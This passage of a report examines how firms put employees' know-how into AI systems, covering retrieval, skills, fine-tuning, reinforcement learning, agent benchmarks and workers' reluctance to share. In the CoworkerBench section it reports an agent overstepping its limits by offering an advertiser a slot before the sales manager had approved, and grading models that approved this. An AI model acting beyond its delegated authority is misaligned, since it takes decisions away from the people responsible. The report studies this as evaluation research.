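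The comparison would also come out differently now. To be of any use to a support agent, GPT-3 needed a lot of extra training in expressing empathy, pointing to the right documents and avoiding unprofessional language. Today's general models do all of these fairly well before a customer adds any data. So some of what the 2020 tool gained from the company's chats would now be available to any competitor with a subscription, though it is unclear how much. The chats also contained a great deal about the company's own software, and a general model could learn about that only from the public documentation.

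Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the support study as a case of AI overcoming Polanyi's paradox by distilling workers' rules of thumb from their records. They also argue that such knowledge can become alienable, meaning that someone other than the person who holds it can own it. The study is decent evidence that AI can distill these rules, but much weaker evidence that the company ended up owning something of its own, because exclusive rights to a rule as general as "ask more questions first" are of little use to a firm.

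Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, come closest to separating the two kinds of knowledge. They wrote 42 tasks of the sort that arise when a company overhauls the software behind its accounts, orders and stock. They labelled each task by whether its answer could come only from the customer's own systems, from public knowledge about such software, or from the question itself. They then tested five leading general models with and without a curated collection of the customer's records.

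The records raised accuracy by 64.3 points on tasks that required information found only in the customer's systems, and by 18.1 points on tasks where public knowledge was enough. They made no detectable difference on the remaining tasks, where a gain would have meant that something was wrong with the scoring. The average gain across all tasks was 28.9 points, but part of it came from information the model could have found elsewhere. A company that measured only the average would therefore overestimate how much its models had learned that outsiders could not know.

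Newer general models will not close the 64-point gap unless the customer's records leak. But the tasks test whether a model can look up facts in a prepared collection, which is not the same as learning a skill. *Wnuan* (2026) has a similar limit. It trained a general model on one enterprise's policies, technical standards and procedures until the model could answer questions about them from its weights alone. The model gained firm-specific knowledge, but only knowledge that someone had already written down.

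The experiments therefore fall in opposite corners of the earlier table of knowledge. Cho and colleagues captured knowledge that is tacit and general, while *TILES* and *Wnuan* deal with knowledge that is codified and firm-specific. The support studies probably captured some of each, along with some of the tacit, firm-specific know-how that a company would most want, but their results can't show how much.

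### Swapping the records

A company could find out by training the same model on different firms' records. Suppose the appliance company makes four versions of a current general model and gives each one all its written policies and notes. One version gets no further training. The other three train on equal numbers of support tickets, one using tickets from a clothing shop, one from a rival appliance seller and one from the company itself. Each version decides the same thousand refund cases, and reviewers who don't know which version made a decision judge whether it was right. The figures are invented.

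| Tickets used in training | Decisions judged right |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| A clothing shop's | 78% |
| A rival appliance seller's | 81% |
| The company's own | 86% |

The clothing shop's tickets add 4 points, which reflect general good practice because that shop has never sold a mixer. The rival's tickets add 3 more, which looks like industry know-how. The company's own tickets add another 5 that the other businesses' records didn't provide. Those 5 points can't have come from the written documents, because every version already had those documents.

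The last 5 points may not be firm-specific, though. The company's agents might simply be better than the rival's, in which case their tickets would help anybody. To check, the company needs the swap in the other direction as well. Write Q(A, B) for the score of a model trained on firm A's tickets and tested on firm B's cases. The firm-specific part is then

S = ½ × {[Q(A, A) − Q(B, A)] + [Q(B, B) − Q(A, B)]}

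If A's agents are better all round, that raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so the advantage cancels out. If a model trained on the rival's tickets scores 80 on the rival's cases and one trained on the appliance company's tickets scores 79, then S = ½ × (5 + 1) = 3. Three of the 5 points are specific to the firm, and the other 2 come from the company's better agents.

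Some of those 3 points could still come from plain facts missing from the notes, like the bad batch of mixers. To check, the company could interview its agents, as the earlier team did with the tutors, add what they say to every version's notes and run the test again. If the company's own tickets still help more than the rival's, the remaining difference comes from firm-specific know-how that its agents could not, or would not, put into words. Agents may have reason to leave things out if they expect a model to take their work.

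The general model used for comparison also has to be current. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that the company trained on about a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of its own data. Google's engineers compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding general model, on public tests and on the everyday work of Google's developers. Gemini 3 was already out, but they used the older model because their internal test data were most complete for it. Gemini 3 might have some of the same advantages over Gemini 2.5 Pro without training on Google's internal data. Repeating the test with each new general model would show which advantages last.

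Rivals will rarely share their tickets, so the most likely organiser is a supplier that already serves several companies in the same trade, if its clients agree. If each version decided a separate thousand cases, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 3.5 points, which is more than the firm-specific part in the example. Giving every version the same cases would narrow that margin, and several thousand cases would be safer.

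## Which methods put a company's knowledge into an AI system?

In the ticket-swapping test, the appliance company gives every version of its model the same written notes and also trains three of them on tickets. The notes are in the context layer, and the tickets end up in the parameter layer. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to work out what a firm can still do with a piece of knowledge after capturing it. The firm can open, correct or delete a note, but once training has spread a ticket's influence over millions of weights, nobody can reliably remove that influence. A firm can also replace an outdated note in a minute, while outdated behavior learned in training lasts until someone retrains the model.

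### Looking records up

Retrieval software splits the company's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support agents' messages. When a customer writes, the software converts the message the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. Many current systems let the model search again if the first results look wrong. The company needs only readable records and an index that someone keeps current. Because the model receives the records' exact wording, retrieval suits refund rules and product specifications.

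Retrieved knowledge is only as current as the company's files. Suppose the company has cut its refund window from sixty days to thirty but left the old policy in a folder. The two documents are nearly identical, so a search by meaning may return either. Somebody has to delete the old policy or mark it as replaced.

For plain facts, letting a model look things up seems to work much better than training it on them. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) tested this with multiple-choice questions about news events that were not in the original training data of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model got about 48 per cent right unaided, 59 per cent after training on several rewordings of the material, and 88 per cent when it could look the material up. Today's models are far more capable, but a support desk whose facts change every week still has little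 reason to train a model on those facts.

The hard part is finding the right record. Microsoft 365, an office software suite, holds more than 19.5 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data and gains 90 billion emails and 15 billion chat messages a week, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. He argues that access to this data isn't enough, because a model has to identify what matters for the task. He says Microsoft's Work IQ product solves this problem, but he gives no measurements.

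### Written skills and agent memory

A skill is a folder of instructions that someone has written for a model rather than for staff. It covers one kind of job and includes any scripts or templates the job needs. Anthropic introduced the format for its Claude models in October 2025. The model starts with only the name and a short description of each skill and opens the folder when a task calls for it, so a company can keep hundreds of them. The appliance company might write one called "refunds outside the window", which tells the model to check for a bad batch before refusing a refund.

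Someone has to be able to state a procedure before it can become a skill, so skills can capture only what the refund agent could put into words. They are maxims, like the ones Ryle's chess player recited, although a strong general model is much better than that player at seeing when a maxim applies. Skills go out of date as manuals do, perhaps with worse results, because a person will probably notice that her colleagues have stopped following an obsolete rule, while a model may follow it for months.

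With agent memory, the model writes notes as it works, such as "the repair shop doesn't answer on Fridays", and reads them in later sessions, so no person has to write them. According to Ekelhart and colleagues, these notes tend to mix a general lesson with the names and figures of the case that prompted it, which makes the lesson hard to reuse safely elsewhere.

A model that keeps its own notes can also lose what it has learned when it rewrites them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that kept a playbook of lessons from its tasks and rewrote the whole playbook after each one. A single rewrite cut the playbook from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's score fell from 66.7 per cent to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored with no playbook. The researchers' remedy was to have the model add and edit small, separate entries instead.

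### Models that interview staff

A company can also have a model interview employees about what they know. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that documents a table in a company database by talking to employees. It starts with only the table's name and columns. It questions a junior employee, updates its description, scores the description from 0 to 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue or talk to someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

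The researchers ran 864 simulated interviewing rounds in invented companies of 20 to 200 employees. In each company one specialist knew everything about the table, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to others like an infection. In 94.9 per cent of rounds the agent produced a description that mentioned every column, often without meeting the specialist, whom it reached in only 14 per cent of rounds at the largest companies. So it can combine what different people partly know into an answer, which a human interviewer with limited time would struggle to do.

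The 94.9 per cent is a weak result, though, because the agent already had the column names. When another language model compared its descriptions with the originals, it rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The employees were also language models, and all their knowledge was text in their instructions, so the simulation contains no knowledge that people can't put into words. Real employees also forget and get busy, and some would rather not answer. Kunumi, the Brazilian company behind the work, has begun trying the agent on its own staff. Zuin and colleagues report better documentation so far but give no figures.

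The interviews produce another document for the context layer. It goes out of date like any other, but the company can have the agent repeat the interviews every month, which it could hardly afford with human interviewers.

### Following one correction into the weights

Suppose the appliance company's assistant drafts a refusal to the customer who wrote on day 41, and the refund agent replaces it with a refund and an apology. Ekelhart and colleagues work through a hypothetical example of a similar correction, in which a support worker overrules an assistant and grants a hardship exception.

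First, a log stores the assistant's draft, the agent's reply and her name. A quality team then reviews the reply and approves it as an example to follow. Software indexes the reply so the assistant can retrieve it when a similar message arrives. Up to this point, the correction is in the context layer, and anyone with access can read it, see who made it and remove it.

The same log entry can also become a preference pair, which consists of the rejected draft and the accepted reply. Training on many such pairs makes replies like the accepted ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. This is a form of fine-tuning, and companies often do it with an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original model untouched. A block of weights W in a language model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The usual kind of adapter learns two thin grids, B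 (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and the model then computes with

W + BA

in place of W. The two grids hold 65,536 numbers between them, which is 0.4 per cent of the original. The company can discard BA and get the old model back. But it can't discard only the refund agent's contribution, because every pair in the training set has pushed on the same numbers.

Finally, the company may build a new assistant from the tuned one, perhaps by training it on the tuned model's answers. The new assistant can then reflect the employee's judgement even though its training data never included her reply. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that deleting logs after ninety days does little about a model tuned on them in the second week. If she leaves, she loses access to all of this while the company can keep using it.

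Unless the log records that the mixer came from a bad batch, the correction shows only that a polite customer who asked late got her money back, and a model trained on it could learn to refund polite customers who ask late.

Fine-tuning therefore needs a good number of examples that show the reasons behind them, and a fine-tuned model retains habits better than facts. It goes out of date when the company's practice changes or the supplier releases a better general model. An adapter made for one model doesn't fit another, so the company has to repeat the training on the new one, which it can do cheaply only if it kept the examples. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Microsoft's head of AI, Suleyman (2026), recommends keeping context and memory independent of any one model family, because a firm has to assume that any model it relies on could disappear.

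### BloombergGPT and continued pretraining

Fine-tuning usually works from examples of good answers. In continued pretraining, a company trains an existing model further by having it predict the next word in the company's own raw text. The text needs no labels, but the method requires an enormous amount of it. Google, for example, trained a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of internal data. In December 2025, Amazon began offering this method to outside customers through Nova Forge, which lets them start from partly trained versions of Amazon's models and mix their own data into the remaining training.

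Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, went further in 2023 and trained a model from scratch. *BloombergGPT*, by Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The team had a budget of 1.3 million hours on specialised chips, which would cost 2.6 million dollars at two dollars an hour, before salaries. The model clearly beat open general models of similar or larger size on financial tasks, above all on Bloomberg's internal tests of whether a news story was good or bad for a company.

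BloombergGPT's lead over general models lasted only weeks. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of OpenAI's models. On a test of linked questions about financial reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. GPT-4 was also better at judging the tone of financial news, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

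People often cite this episode as proof that training on company data is a waste of money. I doubt it proves that much.

Only about 5 billion of the 363 billion financial tokens were Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis. Most of the rest came from the web, other news outlets and company filings. BloombergGPT therefore learned mainly industry knowledge that others had already written down, which a larger general model could also learn. Outsiders couldn't run Bloomberg's internal tests, so the comparison leaves out the tasks where the company's own standards mattered most.

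### Practising in a private environment

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in a private environment that contains copies of the company's software, a stock of realistic tasks and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. The model attempts each task many times and learns from the scores. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes this process for Excel. The model acts on a spreadsheet, software carries out the action, a grader scores the result and training updates the weights. Microsoft says the resulting small model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. It bases this claim on user feedback, which can't show how well the model handles rare tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

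This method depends more on the grader than on old records. A spreadsheet total is right or wrong, but the company has to decide what a good refund is before it can grade one. Even if the refund agent can't state her standard, she can score the model's attempts, and the model can learn the standard from her scores. The trained model keeps the ways of working that scored well, including some nobody at the firm ever used. It goes out of date when the software or the standard changes.

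Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a service of this kind in June, initially as a private preview that Microsoft's engineers set up with each customer. Customers bring documents, transcripts and workflows, and get back tuned models, skills and the software that runs them, so the service covers both layers. Only people who could see the underlying data may use a model built from it. This rule is sensible, but it probably means that a model for the whole company can learn only from what the whole company may read. In 2025, OpenAI launched a simpler counterpart, reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the tasks and a grader for OpenAI's o4-mini model. Microsoft has also begun licensing its models' weights to customers, who may run them only in Microsoft's cloud, according to Dobler's *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (2026).

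Microsoft and its customers published the results below. Most come from Microsoft AI's product page, *Microsoft Frontier Tuning*. The Land O'Lakes result comes from a Microsoft manager quoted in Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026). Bersin's company is a Microsoft customer.

| Customer | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's HR department | Completed tasks rose from 13% to 87% | Not stated |
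| AT&T | Better at standard 5G network analysis, at a fiftieth of the cost | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Woven by Toyota | 44% of code fixes that had needed human rework were ready to use | General models it already ran |
| Alaska Airlines | 91% accuracy in classifying aircraft reports | GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse |
| Optimizely | Score on a test of writing code for A/B experiments rose from 66.1 to 83.6 | The same model before tuning |
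| Land O'Lakes | More accurate on butter formulation, and ten times as cost-efficient | GPT-5.5 |

These are good results for small models on narrow tasks, and the savings may be reason enough to buy, but they are much weaker evidence that the models captured know-how. Microsoft gives no details of the HR tasks, and the agent that completed 13 per cent of them may have lacked the HR department's documents. Woven's figure covers only cases where the general models had fallen short, so it excludes any cases they got right and the tuned model would have got wrong.

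The Land O'Lakes project comes closest to this report's question, because its training data included Teams messages and emails that employees wrote while working on butter formulation. But nobody has published a comparison between the tuned model and a general model that could look up the same messages, so we can't tell whether the tuned model learned the employees' judgement or just had their information.

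### Learning by doing the job

An agent can also learn on the job, from the work itself and from people's corrections, and keep what it learns in its notes or its weights. Microsoft says that its tuned systems improve with every interaction. Bersin describes Microsoft's own crisis-management agent, which had no answers for some problems that arose during the wars in Ukraine and Iraq, such as employees without phones or internet and families who had to be relocated. Microsoft is using reinforcement learning to update the agent with the new policies. Neither Microsoft nor Bersin has published a measurement of how much such an agent improves over months of real work.

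Corrections are an uneven source of lessons because they reach the system only when someone notices an error, and an uncorrected reply may look like an approved one. If a busy support agent sends a mediocre draft without changing it, the log records that she accepted it. A model trained on enough of those entries will learn to write mediocre drafts.

Checking decisions against their results would be useful, but ordinary company records rarely link the two. *MiniCorp* (2026) makes this argument about agents trained to run businesses, which would need records that connect each decision to what each person knew at the time, what others had said, and what happened afterwards. As a substitute, it proposes a simulated office and market that researchers can save at any point and rerun with a different decision. This would supply the outcomes missing from the bank's records of refused loans, but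 only as far as the simulated customers behave like real ones. A related problem is working out which steps in a long workflow deserve credit for the result, which Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning Research and Applied Science* lists among its fundamental challenges.

Learning on the job should keep a model's knowledge more current than any other method, as long as people who know the job keep correcting it. Correcting it gets harder once the human agents are out of practice at handling refunds themselves.

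### Missing context or missing ability?

Avini and Trez (2026) argue in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* that company AI projects increasingly fail because models lack a structured account of how the firm decides and works, rather than because the models are too weak. They leave validation to future work, and Avini works for a company that deploys such systems. Tests of agents on simulated company work give more mixed results.

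Weak models could explain the low early scores. In 2025 the best agent completed about 30 per cent of the tasks in *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software firm, and models have improved greatly since. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the records of an invented financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. The four strongest models got between 22 and 25 of 27 questions right when the agents could run code and the question or a company document stated every rule needed for the answer.

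The researchers, whose employer built the test, then wrote eight questions that depended on something no document stated. In one, a customer's contract shows a service credit of zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five points off, up to a maximum of fifteen, for each month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. The agent has to find that remark and count the tickets. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right, and four of the six models never got more than 6.

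The data contained the answers the agents needed. On one question, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra even inferred an unwritten rule from the company's records. An old report listed a salesperson's deals and the amounts the company expected from each, without explaining how it calculated them. Both models worked out the method and applied it correctly to the current deals in all twelve attempts.

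The agents did far worse when they had to choose between similar records. In one question, a customer had received several versions of a renewal offer, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. Another question depended on which of two project lists the engineers still used. Together, the agents answered these two questions correctly once in 72 attempts. The stronger agents searched less for these two questions than for any other and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible record and stopped searching.

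The second problem arose partly because the agents lacked context, which someone at the company could supply with a one-line note saying which list is current. But the agents also missed something a good new employee would have noticed, that one list hadn't changed for months. Writing the note is the easier fix. The test covers only eight questions about one company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

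### Knowing whose decision it is

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) points out that most tests of AI measure isolated tasks, although most valuable work happens inside organisations. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested organisational work directly, using models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Each agent spends a simulated working day in a job, and other language models play its colleagues. The 100 tasks are technically easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an email. The researchers made sure the agent could learn everything expected of it from its files or its colleagues.

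| What the check required | Passed, average of 11 models | Passed, three strongest set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational judgement, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3% | 74.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, completed 84 per cent of tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 50 per cent in all three. One task was to rearrange a television schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. The model did this well, but in two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which was in its files, showed that the model should have waited.

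An agent had the file and could do the work, but it got the same task right one day and wrong the next because it didn't reliably consider whose decision it was. Barres and colleagues had models judge the agent's work on the two bad days without giving them the list of checks, and the models approved it in all 30 readings. Fable 5.2 reasoned that the scheduler had the authority to give out the slot.

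Professionals who did the same jobs without AI help also struggled, passing only 39.6 per cent of the checks, though they worked against a clock that ran eight times too fast. The average agent did far better than the professionals on technical work and as well as they did on discretion. The professionals were new to their simulated companies too, which suggests that some of what they and the agents lacked was experience of the particular firm. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, so the scores understate how well agents would do on ordinary office work.

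Better general models may not close this gap by themselves. More reasoning reduced the agents' failures to act when they should have by 30 per cent, but their failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. Across 15 models, a broad index of ability correlated weakly with the pass rate on keeping confidences (0.30) and strongly with the pass rate on everything else (0.87). The 0.30 figure is based on only 36 checks, and human reviewers and the grading model agreed least on those.

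Training on a company's records may not do much to teach a model when to wait, because the records rarely show when someone chose to hold off. A log shows the offers an experienced scheduler sent, but not that she held one until the sales manager called back. To teach this, a company would have to record decisions to wait, or correct the model each time it acts too soon.

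## Will employees hand over what they know?

Several methods for putting know-how into a model need employees' deliberate help. Someone has to answer the interviewing agent's questions, correct the assistant's drafts and grade its practice attempts, and the best person for this is usually the one whose job the model is learning. She may keep some of what she knows to herself because she expects her employer to use it against her, which is called withholding.

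Employers have met resistance when collecting workers' know-how before. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor thought that factory workers held a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" that managers ought to write down. He sent managers onto shop floors with stopwatches and notebooks to time every stage of every job. According to Sarah O'Connor's column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), managers then began telling workers exactly how to do each task and how long to take. Workers hated this, and strikes broke out where managers introduced Taylor's methods.

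O'Connor argues that training AI on white-collar expertise needs employees' consent and active collaboration, so companies can't just observe and time people at work. She cites Bridgewater, an investment firm that wanted a model to pick out news relevant to its decisions. General models got this right about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. A smaller model that Bridgewater fine-tuned with its own experts and data got about 85 per cent right.

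Companies don't always need employees' consent, though. The support agents whose chats trained the 2020 tool only had to do their ordinary jobs, because the company already recorded the chats. The refund agent can't keep her decisions out of the ticket log, but she can leave out her reasons by ringing the repair shop instead of messaging it, picking "goodwill" from the menu and leaving the notes field empty. The log then lacks the cue she acted on, as the bank's records lacked the loan officer's phone calls, and more tickets of the same kind won't supply it. This takes her almost no effort, and her manager would struggle to tell it from ordinary haste.

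### What workers would keep back

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer questionnaires. They asked about expertise that went beyond the employer's manuals, training materials and stored messages, and that the employer would lose if the worker left. More than 80 per cent said they had some or a lot of it in areas such as dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data. Workers may overestimate their expertise, but they can decide to withhold knowledge only if they believe they have it.

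Everyone then watched one of two short animated videos about AI at work. Both showed AI helping with customer calls, expense reports and slides. Only one explained that companies can train such systems on recordings of employees doing those tasks. Cullen and colleagues chose at random who saw which, so later differences in the answers should come from that explanation. This is the share of people who were unwilling to do each of five things for their employer:

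| Request | Did not hear about training on work data | Heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Accept additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Share work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Share work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Averaged over the five requests, refusals rose from about 13 to 17 per cent. The paper correctly calls this a 35 per cent increase in withholding, but that makes the change sound larger than it is, since more than four in five people still didn't refuse a typical request. Documentation was the only request for which the difference was statistically significant on its own. Those who heard the explanation were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that result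 wasn't statistically clear.

The sample was also not typical of American workers, since about 72 per cent managed somebody and 34 per cent belonged to a union. Respondents faced no consequences for saying they would refuse.

A March 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment in which refusing meant giving up money. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people on Prolific watched one of two similar videos and were then offered a $10 bonus to sell their past survey answers for AI training. Of those whose video said that AI can learn from such records, 41 per cent refused, against 25 per cent of the others. The first group was also less willing to take part in future surveys at their usual rate. Companies are already building models that answer market research questions in place of people, so the threat to participants was real.

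In the first survey, only 5 per cent of the comparison group refused a similar request, even though it offered no payment. How people are asked may therefore matter as much as what they know about AI. But that survey took place in early 2025, when fewer than one in ten people could answer three basic questions about how far AI depends on data made by humans. Many more will have heard about this dependence by now.

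### When holding back makes sense

Cullen and colleagues built a model of what a sensible worker would do. It has one firm, several workers and two periods, which we can call this year and next year. Each year the firm and each worker bargain over a wage, and the worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use and reveal. Hiding it takes effort. The firm can't write a contract that pays her for revealing it, because it doesn't yet know what she knows, and neither side can commit this year to a wage for next year.

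Suppose the refund agent produces work worth 10 and splits the gains from employing her equally with the company. Without AI the company gets nothing from an empty desk, so the gain is 10 and her wage is 5. Now suppose that this year's records train a model that could do work worth 6 at her desk. The company gains only 4 by keeping her, and her wage falls to 2. In general her wage next year is

w = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

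where θ is the value of her work, α is the value of what the model could do without her, and γ is her share of the gains. She knew more than the model all along, and the company still keeps her on, but her bargaining position is worse because she has taught it.

Whether the refund agent should share what she knows depends on whether her colleagues do. Suppose a second agent handles the same kinds of refund, and a model trained on both agents' records is worth 8. If her colleague has shared everything, adding her records raises the model's value from 6 to 8 and lowers her wage from 2 to 1. If her colleague has hidden everything, adding her records raises the model's value from 0 to 6 and lowers her wage from 5 to 2. Suppose also that hiding her knowledge takes effort she would give up 2 in wages to avoid. She should then share if her colleague shares, because hiding would save her 1 in wages,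 and hide if her colleague hides, because it would save her 3. The same two people in the same jobs could therefore end up both sharing or both hiding.

If hiding knowledge is free, everyone in the model hides everything, and the firm and all its workers end up worse off than if AI had never existed. Under some conditions, then, a firm would do better to promise credibly that it won't train AI on its workers' data. But this result relies on the odd assumption that workers can hide knowledge only by not using it, so output falls whenever the data does. The refund agent can make the right decision without writing down why. The company would then lose the training data but still get the right decision, and the harm to this year's work would be much smaller than in the model.

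### Selling data one person at a time

Cullen and colleagues also asked the people who had heard the explanation about three possible policies. The most popular would let each worker decide whether the employer could use her data for AI, and at what price. The paper reports support for it as about 70 per cent in the text but 64 per cent in the chart. About 46 per cent supported a ban on using work data for AI, and about the same share supported a right for workers to sell their data as a group.

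The popular policy does remove the reason to hide knowledge. If the company can't use her records without paying her, the refund agent is paid more when her records are better. But the payments can total much less than the records are worth. In the example of the two agents, leaving wages aside, either one's records yield a system worth 6, and both sets together yield one worth 8. The company will have a system worth 6 without the refund agent's records, so she can't ask for more than the 2 they add. The same limit applies to her colleague. Even if both negotiate well enough to get the full value of what they add, they receive 4 between them for a system worth 8, and the company keeps the rest.

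This happens whenever workers know overlapping things:

Σⱼ [α(all) − α(all except j)] ≤ α(all) − α(none)

The left side of the inequality adds up what each worker's data contributes when it is added last, and the right side is what all the data is worth together. Here, that gives 2 + 2 ≤ 8 − 0. Workers do worse when there are three identical agents. If any one agent's tickets are enough to train a model worth 6 and the others' tickets add nothing, the price of everyone's data is zero. Their wages also fall, because the company can replace each agent with a model trained on the other two agents' tickets. Even an agent who could claim the whole gain from her employment would earn 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 10 without AI.

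People seem to ask less for their data when they consider that others could supply it. Cullen and colleagues asked people on Prolific what they would charge for a 100-minute survey meant to train AI. Some were first reminded that the researchers might use somebody else's data if the price was too high. They asked for $37 on average, compared with $49 among those who were not reminded.

If the agents bargain together, the company has no system without a deal, so the two sides bargain over the full 8. With equal bargaining strength, the agents get 4, compared with 2 if each sells separately on the same terms. If the union then shares the proceeds so that nobody earns less by revealing more, its members have no reason to hide anything. In the model, both the company and the workers then do at least as well as they would without AI.

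The bargaining model makes this look easier than it would be. It assumes that an AI system trained on none of the employees' data is worth nothing, but a company can buy a general system. If that system could already do work worth 5 at the refund desk, the agents would be bargaining over only 3. The bargaining model also assumes that the company loses the data if talks fail. But a company that trained a system on the tickets last spring already has them in that system's weights, and it probably has years of tickets from people who have since left.

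Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the union's members would disagree among themselves, because a top agent's records may be worth far more than a beginner's. The workers in their analysis also have no other employer to go to. A real agent could take an offer from another appliance company, which would keep her wage from falling below that offer as long as the other company didn't have a similar AI model.

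### Sharing with a colleague and sharing with a machine

People hide things from one another at work for many reasons, so employees who refuse to help train a model might be reluctant to share what they know with anyone. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested this with 61 professionals in human resources, sales, marketing and management. Each worked through a realistic case, such as a customer who wanted a bigger renewal discount than the salesperson could approve. They wrote down a decision and their reasons, then explained the decision to two simulated coworkers. Software condensed all this into a reusable skill, which they could correct. Finally, they decided whether to let others in the organisation use it. Song and colleagues told a random half that the users would be human professionals, and the other half that the users would be AI systems.

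Of the 31 people asked to share with humans, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI. A gap that large would come up by chance about one time in forty, but its true size is very uncertain because only eight people refused. Five people in the AI group mentioned being replaced, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that comes with expertise if they shared (4.1 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale).

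Other worries were the same in both groups. About a quarter of the participants feared that somebody would use their advice out of context. Of the people who agreed to share, 87 per cent released their written reasoning to AI, but 65 per cent released their conversations. They also released conversations less often than reasoning when the reader was a person. One participant thought conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled". This makes it harder for a company to capture judgement, because people often show it more clearly in conversation than in a prepared explanation.

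The participants were paid to respond to invented cases, so they had less to lose than an employee whose own manager is asking, and real reluctance could be greater. But employers can also give real employees reasons to say yes. The group sharing with AI said they would be more willing if they got credit when someone reused their knowledge and could correct or withdraw it. Both mattered more to them than to the group sharing with humans.

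A large consulting firm is now testing whether credit encourages employees to share what they know. Its employees can create "AI coworkers", agents trained on what one employee knows. Cullen and Perez-Truglia registered the trial in July (*Creating AI Coworkers*, 2026), and the firm invited about 5,000 people in roughly 300 teams. The firm tells half the teams that creators will get recognition, better chances of promotion and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. It tells the other half nothing about rewards. It also tells a random half of the employees that it may combine similar AI coworkers and, in teams offered credit, share that credit in proportion to what each creator contributed. It tells the rest that it will keep the AI coworkers separate, so they will be competing with their colleagues.

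The trial's main outcome is whether employees sign up. They also state whether their answer would change with the number of similar colleagues who sign up, as in the example of the two refund agents. The trial runs until July 2027, and its registration gives no results. The researchers expect only 10 to 20 per cent of those invited to answer, and the people who hide the most knowledge may not reply. The rewards are also offered together, so a positive result wouldn't show whether people wanted the promotion or the right to take their AI coworker to the next job.

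*Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) points out that a model trained on an employee's skills might help her do better work faster, or might replace her and lower her pay. The paper leaves open whether, on balance, she would be more or less willing to build it. The right to take the model with her could matter a great deal, because it makes the better outcome more likely.

### Keystrokes at Meta

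In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company said that agents meant to do everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's programme to record employees' activity for AI training. In early June Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Later that month Meta paused the whole programme after some of the collected data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after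 employee data became visible*, 2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, wrote at the time that nobody knew how long the pause would last. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

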